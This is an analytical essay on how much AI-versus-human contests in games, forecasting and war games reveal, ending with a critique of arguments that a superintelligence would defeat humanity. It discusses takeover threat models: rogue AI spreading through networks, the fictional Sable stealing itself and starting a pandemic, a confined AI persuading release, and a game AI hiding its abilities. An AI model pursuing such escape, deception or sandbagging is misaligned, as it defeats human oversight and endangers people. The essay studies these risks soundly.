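Showing through play that an AI loses at most one game in 1,000 takes about 3,000 games without a loss, or about 4,700 with one loss. Deep Blue and Kasparov played six games in nine days in 1997. At that pace, 3,000 games would take more than 12 years.

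These limits differ from best estimates, which also depend on what the forecaster believed before the match. If every loss rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after 30 games without a loss is one in 32, or about 3%. A forecaster who starts with good ratings for both sides should reach a different estimate. Five straight wins would hardly change anyone's forecast for Stockfish against Carlsen, but they could change it a lot for an AI with no record against people.

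The arithmetic also assumes that the chance of a loss stays the same from game to game. That chance changes if the human is learning, so 3,000 wins against 3,000 strangers are weak evidence of how the AI would do in its hundredth game against one determined opponent.

### The conditions of play

Playing more games reduces the error only for the conditions in which those games are played. Results depend on the human opponent, since a program that beats a national champion may lose to the world champion. They also depend on stakes and preparation. Many of Leela's opponents in odds chess were playing casually, while Navara had studied its games before his match.

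People who lose to an AI system at first can beat it later, given time to adapt. People played KataGo for years before anyone found the ring attack, so a short match in that period would have suggested that no human could beat it.

The two sides may also differ in what they can see and how fast they can act. If an AI reacts in a twentieth of the time a person needs, its wins may come from speed, and it might lose under a rule that slowed it down. Whether to count that speed depends on the forecast, because it is an unfair advantage in a test of strategy but a real one in any conflict where nobody would enforce such a rule.

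Finally, the organizers may not run the AI at full strength. KataGo had to move quickly against Shin Jin-seo, so its results are only a lower limit on how well it could play with more time.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

At a 1984 conference, long before Kasparov lost to a computer, a panel of experts could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human at chess, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Kasparov correctly predicted that he would win his 1996 match against Deep Blue by 4–2, according to The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov*.

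Kasparov won his 1996 match against Deep Blue by adapting. Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* describes how he lost the opening game, studied the program's play, found weaknesses, and then won three of the remaining five games and drew two. Observers expected his lead to grow if the match went on.

Most experts predicted that Kasparov would score at least four points out of six in his 1997 rematch with Deep Blue. Lake (1997), at the University of Alberta, also forecast a 4–2 win for him. Kasparov's rating had just reached a new high of 2820, but the evidence about his opponent was a year old. IBM had since doubled the machine's speed and hired grandmaster Joel Benjamin to improve its chess knowledge. Murray Campbell of the IBM team said in AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* that Kasparov could not use the same tricks again.

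Kasparov won the first game against Deep Blue, and people began to talk of a rout. Vardi recalls in *Artificial Intelligence* that IBM had invited him to New York, and that Kasparov's confidence after the win persuaded him to fly home to Houston. Vardi missed the second game, which Deep Blue won. The next three games were draws, and Deep Blue won the last game to take the match 3½–2½.

A simple model shows how little this score reveals about the two players' strength. In the model, each game consists of two half-points, and Kasparov has the same chance of winning each one. If the players are equal, half of the games are draws, as in the actual match.

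| Assumed strength | Kasparov's expected points | Chance that he scores exactly 2½ |
|---|---|---|
| Kasparov 120 rating points stronger | 4 | 4.8% |
| Equal | 3 | 19.3% |
| Deep Blue 120 rating points stronger | 2 | 19.1% |

The result was about four times as likely if the players were equally strong as if the experts' forecast was right. But it was just as likely if Deep Blue was 120 points stronger as if the players were equal, so it doesn't help us choose between those two possibilities. Deep Blue also might not have repeated its performance. In Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, the developers said it could choose differently when given the same position twice, and Campbell added that "minor changes in initial conditions produce large changes in outcome."

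Schaeffer and Plaat denied that the match showed Deep Blue was better than the best human. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. He resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn, missed at least one win in the fourth, and ruined the sixth with a mistake on his seventh move. Their argument has limited force, because failing to convert good positions is a weakness too, and a machine that doesn't get discouraged will benefit from it again in the next match. Levy (1997) compared the result with trends in search speed and playing strength, and placed Deep Blue among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand, which is about as precise a ranking as six games allow.

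The conditions favored the machine in some ways. IBM sponsored the match as well as competing in it. Its team could buy databases of grandmaster games, while IBM had prepared the new version of the machine in secret. The team could also change the program between games, according to *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website.

Kasparov asked for a rematch of ten games over 20 days, with an independent organizer and the records of ten of the machine's games in advance. IBM retired Deep Blue instead, so nobody learned whether he could have adapted as he had in 1996. Top players still drew three matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003. The last major match of this kind was in 2006, when the program Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2.

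### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was the European champion Fan Hui, who lost all five of their formal games in October 2015. He won two of their five informal games, which were faster. Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, looked at the formal games and predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1.

DeepMind estimated the rating of AlphaGo's October 2015 version at about 3140, on a scale where Lee Sedol's was around 3500, so that version should have won about one game in nine against him. In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee.

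DeepMind later rated the March version of AlphaGo at 3739, roughly 600 points above the version that had played Fan. At that rating, AlphaGo should have scored about 80% against Lee, and it did. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rating than it seems, because DeepMind used the match result to help set the scale. Still, it is fairly clear that Lee and the people who trusted his ratings were wrong mainly because they based their forecasts on a version that was five months out of date.

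Lee Sedol's only win against AlphaGo came in the fourth game, when he found a move to which the program had assigned a very low probability, and it played badly for several moves afterwards. He might have been able to produce such positions again in a longer match, but DeepMind improved the program before this could be tested. A newer version played 60 fast online games against leading professionals around New Year 2017 without a loss, then beat Ke Jie 3–0 that May, after which DeepMind retired it from competition.

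Sixty games without a loss are still consistent with a true loss rate of nearly 5%. These games were also fast and spread over many opponents, which made it hard for any one opponent to look for an exploit.

### StarCraft and Dota under changing rules

In a 2016 survey led by Katja Grace, the median machine-learning researcher expected AI to beat the best players of the strategy game StarCraft II in about six years. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. AI seemed to have reached that level several years earlier than the researchers had expected.

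But the conditions explain part of that score. StarCraft has three playable races, and Wünsch played one he didn't normally use in competition. AlphaStar could see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. It averaged fewer actions per minute than the professionals, but in some battles it briefly acted faster and more precisely than any human could. Komincz also faced a different version of the program in each of his five games, so anything he learned in one game might not have applied in the next.

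DeepMind then trained a version that had to move the camera, and Komincz beat it in a live game in January 2019. One game is little evidence, and this version had trained for only a week, so the camera may not be why it lost. Later in 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public servers, with a camera and tighter limits on its actions, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is a strong result, but well short of what people might have inferred from ten wins in ten games against professionals, and the survey question was about the best players in the world.

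Dota 2 provided a longer series of tests. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, played under restricted rules, with far fewer playable characters than the full game.

| Date | Opponents | Result for OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | won 2–1 |
| August 2018 | Two professional teams at the world championship | lost 0–2 |
| April 2019 | OG, the reigning world champions | won 2–0 |
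| April 2019 | 3,193 teams from the public | won 7,215, lost 42 |

The program estimated its chance of winning as soon as the teams had chosen their characters. In the first of these matches, it estimated about 95% and 76% for the two games it won. Spectators chose its characters for the third game, which it lost after estimating its chance at about 3%. A forecaster who knew about the 2–0 lead but not the change in rules would have wrongly predicted a third win.

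The public games are the only trial here with a large sample. OpenAI Five lost 0.58% of them, or odds of about 172 to 1 in its favor. But all 42 losses came against only 29 teams, and one team won ten games in a row. If every team had a 0.58% chance in every game, the probability of a team winning ten given games would be less than one in 10²². That team evidently had a far better chance than the average suggests, presumably because it had found a strategy that the program handled badly. OpenAI had stopped training the program by then, so the program could not adapt.

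### Dogfights, drone races and security contests

In August 2020, an AI from the small American company Heron Systems beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the AI exact information about the other aircraft's position. It also let the AI win with head-on gun attacks, which pilots must avoid in training because they risk a collision. Even under those conditions, five fights are so few that the AI could plausibly have a loss rate as high as 45%.

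Tests have since moved from the simulator to real aircraft. The US Air Force flew an AI-controlled fighter against a human-piloted F-16 in 2023, and in mid-2025 the companies Saab and Helsing ran a similar test with two Gripen fighters, at ranges beyond the pilots' sight. None of them published wins and losses. The flights are evidence that AI can control a fighter in such an exercise, but not that it would usually win.

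Drone racing has clearer scores. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone, Swift, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions, who had a week to practice on the track. If the two sides were evenly matched, Swift would win at least 15 races about 21% of the time, so the result doesn't establish which side was better. Swift reacted several times faster than the pilots. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former league champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi. That is stronger evidence for the machines, though a knockout involves few races and one crash can decide each of them.

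Security contests are harder to interpret because the results depend on who enters and which problems the organizers choose. In 2016, a program called Mayhem won a tournament between machines run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Days later it played against 14 human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last. Its win over other programs did not show how strong it would be against people, for the same reason that ratings from separate pools are not comparable.

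AI systems were doing much better by 2025. In a March contest with about 400 teams, the best AI entries solved 19 of the 20 problems and finished in the top 5%. With so few problems, little except speed separated the strongest teams, and a harder set might have moved the AI entries up or down. In a more realistic test that Stanford researchers reported in December 2025, ten professionals and an AI system called ARTEMIS searched a university's network for security flaws. ARTEMIS found nine valid ones and came second of the 11. That result is for one network and a system from late 2025, and it can't be used to estimate the odds against defenders who are trying to keep the attacker out.

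### How quickly a result goes out of date

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has repeatedly compared a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI programs, or bots, on questions about upcoming events. Each side receives points according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A score of zero means that the bots did as well as the professionals. At −20, they gave the true outcomes about 18% less probability, on a geometric average. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the series:

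| Season | Bot team's average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In mid-2025, these comparisons showed no sign that the bots were catching up. The bots had done worse in each of the last two seasons, and the professionals' lead was far too large to be due to luck. Someone who extended the trend would have predicted another clear win for the humans, but the next comparison, less than a year later, was almost even.

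The blogger Robert de Neufville reversed his view in the same way. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he thinks that was probably true at the time and that the two are now close. He has since worked with Preseen, a company that makes an AI forecaster.

The latest score doesn't prove that the two sides are equal. Wilson reports a *p*-value of 0.935, meaning that equally good teams would show a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. That figure implies a margin of error of about six points either way. The professionals could really be six points ahead, a third of their lead in early 2025, or six points behind.

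The score also depends on which bots represent AI. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so someone who picked a bot at random would have thought much less of AI forecasting. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, although humans held six of the top ten places, down from nine.

Results in the Metaculus Cup, a season-long open contest, changed just as fast. In summer 2025, the best AI came eighth in forecasting 60 events, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). Preseen's program came third in spring 2026. On August 20, with that year's summer contest still running, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, and a human was second, according to de Neufville. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict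 the future* (October 2026).

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, points out that with about 50 questions, luck has a large influence on who finishes first. A winner's rank is also weak evidence about the average entrant of its kind, because a developer with several bots has several chances to be lucky. De Neufville compares the Cup to an exhibition. Part of the AI systems' success there probably comes from the hours they can put in. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week, and Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one question. But some bots could not open web pages that any human could read. By November, Alexander (2026) judged in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters were equal to or better than the top humans on traditional questions. Wilson's data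 alone would not support so strong a conclusion.

The human side of a comparison can also go out of date. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near tie between AI and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The benchmark's human forecasts dated from 2024. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the AI systems kept improving while the human score stayed fixed. That criticism is fair, but the article also relied on a statement that the Metaculus professionals led "by a large margin," which was no longer true by spring.

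A new round of human forecasts would fix the problem with the date but create another. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI to find information and check their analysis, so unless the organizers forbid it, the human team's score will partly reflect AI's skill.

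## What role-played and simulated conflicts can show

Nobody can run a trial conflict between the world's governments and an AI far more capable than any that exists, so people who want to prepare for one act it out. In a role-played exercise, participants play governments, companies and sometimes the AI itself, while a referee decides what their actions achieve. Armed forces have practiced this way for generations, and call it a war game, or a tabletop exercise if the players mainly sit and talk.

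An exercise begins with a scenario, which describes a crisis and how it came about. Each team decides what to do, often without knowing what the others have chosen. The referee then works out the results, describes the new situation and starts another turn. Afterwards, the players discuss what happened and why they acted as they did.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game about countries and companies racing to build advanced AI. Each turn, a team chooses which AI research to pursue and can take two actions of its own invention. The referee tracks every team's budget and military, cyber and diplomatic power, and uses those numbers, often with a roll of the dice, to decide which actions succeed. Players can try anything, so the referee has to make many judgments on the spot, such as how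 much resistance the US government would meet if it tried to nationalize a technology company.

Some shorter exercises need little refereeing, because the organizers write every turn in advance. The players discuss what they would do, but their decisions don't change what happens next.

### The referee problem

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played a rogue AI in an exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. His character became more capable every round, while his own abilities stayed the same. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, he admits that his plans were "probably all worse than what an actual superintelligence could dream up." Trying harder would not have helped, since a weaker player can't reliably find a stronger one's moves.

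The referee can compensate for having a human play the AI by letting the AI's plans succeed more often than a human's would. But then the referee is assuming how much the extra ability achieves, which is what the exercise appears to test. If two club players acted out a match between Stockfish and Carlsen without a computer, the one playing Stockfish would make club-level moves, so at some point the referee would have to announce that Stockfish had found a win. If Stockfish won nine of ten such games, the score would reflect only the referee's opinion of Stockfish.

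Small changes in the referee's assumptions can decide the outcome. Suppose an AI has to complete five steps to take control, and the referee rolls dice for each one. If each step has a 50% chance of success, the AI wins 3% of the games. At 80% per step it wins 33%, and at 95% it wins 77%. Nobody has data to settle whether 80% or 95% is closer to the truth for an AI that doesn't exist yet. Playing a thousand games would give a precise estimate of the win rate at 80% per step, but it wouldn't show whether 80% was the right assumption.

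The same problem arises with more ordinary technology. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues adapted a commercial war game to include combat vehicles that drive themselves or use AI to understand their surroundings. They changed the game's rules and its statistics for combat between units, so they had to choose for themselves how much the AI would help. Field tests can eventually measure this for a vehicle, but for an AI that outthinks its opponents, the closest substitutes are results from narrower contests, such as the persuasion trials.

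### Exercises about advanced AI

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the research organization RAND about an AI that escapes human control. The paper covers four runs, each with two turns and 10 to 16 participants, who play the US president's senior security advisers. In the first turn, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the advisers learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems worldwide. Nobody plays the AI, and neither side wins or loses.

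The participants' main difficulty was deciding whom to blame. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a wider conflict, including around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They could not easily do both. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but doubted that the government knew which ones they were or could shut down only those.

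Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI that had spread so far. That is a reasonable reading of the scenario, but Smith and colleagues had decided how far the AI would spread. The participants' pessimism is therefore evidence about what governments could do after such a spread, not about how likely an AI is to spread that far.

*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes an exercise with a similar puzzle. Players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference.

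European officials had trouble at an even earlier stage. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France responded to simulated cyberattacks by criminals using a government-backed AI model. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of how dangerous its model was. The same delays would help a rogue AI, although the attackers in this scenario were human.

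Intelligence Rising has a longer record, with 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. The teams represent the United States, China and large technology companies, and again nobody plays the AI. When a team builds the most advanced kind of AI, the referee usually rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Even when the teams agreed to slow down and kept their word, the game typically ended with such a roll. The share of games that end in an AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on the odds the referee sets.

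The teams' behavior is more informative. Players representing companies often spoke up for AI safety, but no team delayed releasing its most advanced AI because of an immediate safety concern. The referee offered that choice in almost every game. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. Real executives might be more careful, since players know that the game ends in a few hours and that they can win by developing the most advanced AI first. Gruetzemacher and two of his coauthors also designed and refereed the game, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that this leaves room for bias.

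The AI Futures Project's exercise is closer to a contest between an AI and people, because one participant plays the AI. The project's *About Us* page describes more than 30 runs, each lasting four hours with 8 to 14 players. The story starts in April 2027, when a US company has built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. Dice determine the AI's values. Adler's character had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity.

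Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Every run has included cyberattacks, some an invasion of Taiwan and a few a world war. The AI Futures Project doesn't say how often the AI took control, and neither do the organizers of the other exercises:

| Exercise | Runs | Who played the AI | How often the AI side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency (Smith and colleagues) | 4 | nobody | no winner |
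| European cyber crisis (Shamir and colleagues) | 3 | nobody | no winner |
| Intelligence Rising (Gruetzemacher and colleagues) | 43 | nobody | not reported |
| AI 2027 exercise (AI Futures Project) | more than 30 | one participant | not reported |

One player has described two of the AI Futures games online. In the first, the US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the cautious and competent one but lacked the influence to bring about a pause, and the AIs won easily. The result seems to have depended on which government wanted a pause, though two games are little evidence. The player also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the games.

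Even a complete record of wins would be hard to interpret, because the dice affect whether the AI wants to take control. If it wants to in half of the games and always succeeds, it will win 50% of them. If the organizers change the dice so that it wants to in only one game out of ten, it will win 10%, even though it is just as capable.

The organizers make much more modest claims for their exercises than a win rate would suggest. Smith and colleagues recommend games for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. The AI Futures Project says its exercise is helpful for its own thinking, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching tool that can also help people explore plausible futures. In informal role-plays, one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another to release it. The AI's player has sometimes succeeded, but here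 too both players are human.

### Language models as players

An AI can also take part in a war game itself, instead of being played by a human. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advise a US president during a fictional crisis with China near Taiwan. Three OpenAI models simulated other teams in the same game. The researchers then compared how often the experts and the models chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 did not clearly differ from the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9.

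The more capable models therefore behaved less like the experts, but the experiment can't show whether they played better or worse. The experts and the models never faced each other, and Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action. A team's actions in the first turn also had no effect on the situation in the second.

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, made a similar comparison between six newer models and groups of business students in four simulated crises. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. By the second round, the models were little or no better than chance at predicting what the students would do. Solopova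 and colleagues point out that agreement measures similarity to people, not the quality of the strategy.

Models are also unreliable substitutes for human players. When Lamparth and colleagues told models to simulate a team of pacifists or of "aggressive sociopaths," the models' choices did not change significantly, and the simulated advisers hardly ever disagreed with one another. At George Mason University's National Security Institute (NSI), a model played Russia in a war game about the Arctic. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports that such models tend to behave too rationally, even with instructions about Russia's priorities and institutions. If models played governments facing a rogue AI, the exercise could easily make those governments look calmer and better coordinated than real ones would be.

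Other studies have looked at aggression. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarizes experiments by Rivera and colleagues in which five language models played national leaders. All five escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues later found similar behavior in 12 newer models. These results are a good reason to keep language models away from military decisions, but they don't show whether the models would win, since a player who escalates often may still lose often. In Rivera and colleagues' experiments, a language model also made up the consequences of each action.

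One set of simulations, in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), did produce winners. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises, including three in which a model faced a copy of itself. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Claude Sonnet 4 won 8 of its 12 games against the other models, even though it was the oldest of the three. GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini 3 Flash won 4.

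The ranking also changed with the rules. Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 when the crisis had no deadline and lost all three when it had one. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if the two models were evenly matched under both conditions, one would win all three games without a deadline and the other all three with one only about 3% of the time. However, Payne's scenarios differed in more than their deadlines, so something else may have caused the reversal. A forecaster who had seen only the games without a deadline would have confidently picked the wrong winner for the others. Payne's rules also determined what each military action gained, so even consistent wins would have shown only that a model was good at this simulation.

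Language models could at least make it practical to repeat war games many times. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), published in the CIA's journal, describes software in which language models play open-ended war games and evaluate the outcomes, so a game can be rerun without people. However, if the model is wrong about what an AI could achieve, that error would affect every run. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) warns that such experiments can't replace historical analysis, formal theory or studies of people.

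Organizers can avoid the referee problem for actions they can test. If the AI's side says it will break into a computer network, for example, the organizers could let a real AI system try it on a copy of that network. This part of the exercise would then be a trial match, with the usual limits on what a few trials can show. Organizers can't test in the same way whether an AI could persuade several governments to disarm.

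### What the exercises are good for

The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run war games for US officials during the Cold War, argued that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players in a game can think of some of them. In one AI Futures game, according to a participant, every AI had goals that conflicted with people's, yet the AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they expected to lose control of them. Someone who assumes that a hostile AI would improve itself as fast as possible might never have considered this. In another game, an AI on humanity's side deliberately held back its abilities, and its human allies took this as a sign that it was hostile.

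A real AI might not behave in either way. For instance, it might know how to control its successor. An exercise can show that a move is worth considering, but not how likely it is. Players also can't come up with ideas that no human would think of, and those ideas matter most if the AI is much more capable than people.

Exercises are better evidence about how people coordinate, because participants play themselves or people like them. The officials and analysts who disagreed about attribution in RAND's game and about crisis thresholds in Europe would face similar choices in a real emergency. A government can act on these findings without knowing how likely an emergency is, for example by agreeing on thresholds or setting up a communication channel with China.

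Referees also have to state assumptions that might otherwise stay vague. If a referee rules that an AI can copy itself to a thousand data centers in a week, a network engineer can dispute that specific claim, and the organizers can change the assumption and play again. For example, Smith and colleagues plan to give future players better tools for tracing an attack, to see how much the tools help.

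An exercise is most informative when the AI's side wins even though the referee gives it no superhuman abilities. If a few people with ordinary plans can defeat the teams playing governments, a more capable AI presumably could too, provided the referee judged those plans realistically. A win for the governments is much weaker evidence, because a real AI might find a plan that its human player missed.

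Research on war games gives little support for estimating probabilities from their results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a review by Bartels that describes four kinds of policy game, used to map how experts think a problem works, compare decisions under different conditions, find new options, and judge players' decisions against a standard. None of the four is meant to estimate the odds of an outcome. The most detailed war games take months or more than a year to plan, so organizers can seldom repeat them. A side that wins all four runs of a game could still have a true loss rate of 53%, even if the referee's assumptions are perfect.

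Role-playing has some record of predicting what people will decide. In 2002, the forecasting researcher Kesten Green reported a test on six real conflicts. Role-players reached the same decision as the real parties 64% of the time on average, while game theorists predicted it correctly 37% of the time and people using unaided judgment 28%. The parties and the role-players were all human, so Green's results support using role-play to forecast how governments would respond to a rogue AI, but not whether their response would stop it.

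## From games to a conflict between AI and humanity

Role-playing a crisis can show how governments might respond to a hostile AI, but someone still has to judge whether the response would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that it would fail against a superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Their chapter on the fight is titled "We'd Lose," according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

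Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task and is "smarter than humanity collectively." They don't think any existing system comes close. In the Lawfare review *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports that they compare a fight between humanity and a superintelligence to cavalry from 1825 meeting a modern army. They expect a superintelligence to think thousands of times faster than people, copy itself in minutes and use science that nobody has discovered yet.

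### The argument and its premises

Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how humanity would lose. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they say that if they played Stockfish 17, they couldn't predict its moves but could predict that it would win. They think the same is true of AIs acting in the real world, which extends Yudkowsky's 2008 argument about Kasparov beyond chess.

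Stockfish's opponents know all the rules of chess, but people facing a superintelligence may not know everything that is possible. Cavalry officers facing a modern army would lose to inventions they had never heard of and could not have predicted from what they knew about horses.

The book also tells a story about an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself from its developer, starts a pandemic, and later builds microscopic factories that take over the planet. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible version of events. The story is an illustration, so finding a way to stop Sable would not refute the forecast.

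The forecast needs four premises:

1. An AI has goals that conflict with humanity's, and it acts on them.
2. It is much better than people at the things that decide the conflict.
3. The world leaves room for much better play than ours.
4. Humanity's starting advantages are not large enough to make up the difference.

People dispute all four of these claims about a conflict between AI and humanity, but nobody has to argue for them in a match between Stockfish and Carlsen. The rules of chess make the players opponents and start them with equal pieces, and decades of games have shown how much better than humans a program can play.

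### Whether an AI would fight at all

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict because engineers don't write an AI's goals. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what it will pursue in new circumstances. They compare this to evolution, which favored humans who survived and reproduced, yet resulted in people who crave ice cream. An AI with similarly odd goals might have no use for people.

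Kraus points out that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas a company can stop training, test the system and change it, and has to sell a useful product that complies with the law. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, doubt that long-term goals would appear at all in a system trained on short tasks. Their example is GPT-3, the leading language model when they wrote, which learned by predicting one piece of text at a time. If its goal had been a high total score over a long text, it could have written "blah" over and over. The first few would score badly, but after about ten, each further "blah" would be easy to predict and would score almost perfectly. GPT-3 didn't do this, because its training rewarded each prediction separately.

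The example is a good argument about systems trained in that way. Kraus notes that companies are now trying to build agents that work towards a distant goal on their own, and the example is less reassuring about those. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training a system to succeed at such work also trains it to want things. But wanting to finish a task is very different from wanting to control the world, and two parties with different goals can often make a deal. Results from chess and Go can't settle these questions, because the rules of those games make the players opponents.

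### Intelligence and power

Even a very intelligent AI might not be good at gaining power. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, another review of the book, gives an example from the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped build the atomic bomb and Alan Turing helped break German codes, but none of them gained much political power. Roosevelt, Churchill and Truman stayed in charge because they controlled the resources that made the scientists' ideas useful.

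Barak and Edelman cite scores from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who became doctors had scored 1.2 standard deviations above average. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored only 0.85 above average, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. If leadership depended mainly on processing information quickly, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

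That comparison is unfair because the test's highest grade was only two standard deviations above average, so no occupation could have averaged three. A larger problem is that only humans took the test. In *Won't machines be fundamentally uncreative, or otherwise fatally flawed?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine dodos making films in which human invaders freeze in existential despair and the birds peck them to death. In reality, humans had no flaw that cancelled out their advantages. Modest differences in intelligence among people may well matter less than wealth or charm, but a difference as large as the one between people and dodos matters more than either.

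The wartime scientists are also an imperfect comparison. They could not have enriched uranium without thousands of other people, and there is little sign that they wanted to replace their governments. An AI that could do the work of those thousands itself would depend less on whoever was in charge. Until it controlled factories and laboratories, though, it would still need people's help, as Fermi did, and would have to persuade, pay or deceive them to get it.

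Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since even a very clever adult can struggle to persuade a child to give up a toy. The persuasion trials are some evidence against their view, because AI systems changed more minds than elite debaters did. But the people in those trials had agreed to talk, and most of the effect faded within months.

### A strong player with weak spots

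An AI that is "better at almost every mental task" could still be worse than people at some. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't do anything. People can see that the game is a draw, because Black can move the king back and forth forever. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the draw that the rules impose after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. Stockfish can beat everyone without understanding such positions, because this weakness helps only an opponent who can reach one, as Restrepo did when he locked the pawns to draw with Leela.

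In *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?*, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no. They call the idea "Hollywood logic" and write that real AIs have nothing like the fatal flaws of machines in films. They are right that no law of nature balances a strength with a weakness. But KataGo had a critical flaw, and *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), FAR.AI's account of the discovery, rejects the assumption that such flaws must disappear once a system is superhuman. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that people found KataGo's flaw by repeatedly attacking a frozen copy, and that a superintelligence would notice the attacks and learn from them.

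Language models have been uneven in a more ordinary way. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* reports that in 2025, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average, and every model they tested did substantially worse. A person's skill at one task is often a good guide to their skill at similar ones, but this is much less true of AI. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026), by researchers at Google, reports that models good at complex writing and coding still fail some tasks that most people find simple.

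A single weak spot can hold back an otherwise excellent system. Suppose a plan to take control needs ten abilities, and the AI has a 99% chance of success with each of nine but only a 20% chance with the tenth. The plan then works about 18% of the time, and perfecting the other nine would raise that only to 20%. One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI* identifies memory as a weakness of this kind in recent models. The AI could avoid the problem by choosing a plan that doesn't need the tenth ability, or by getting people to do that part. To rely on a weak spot, people would need to know that every workable plan requires the weak ability and that the AI won't improve at it first.

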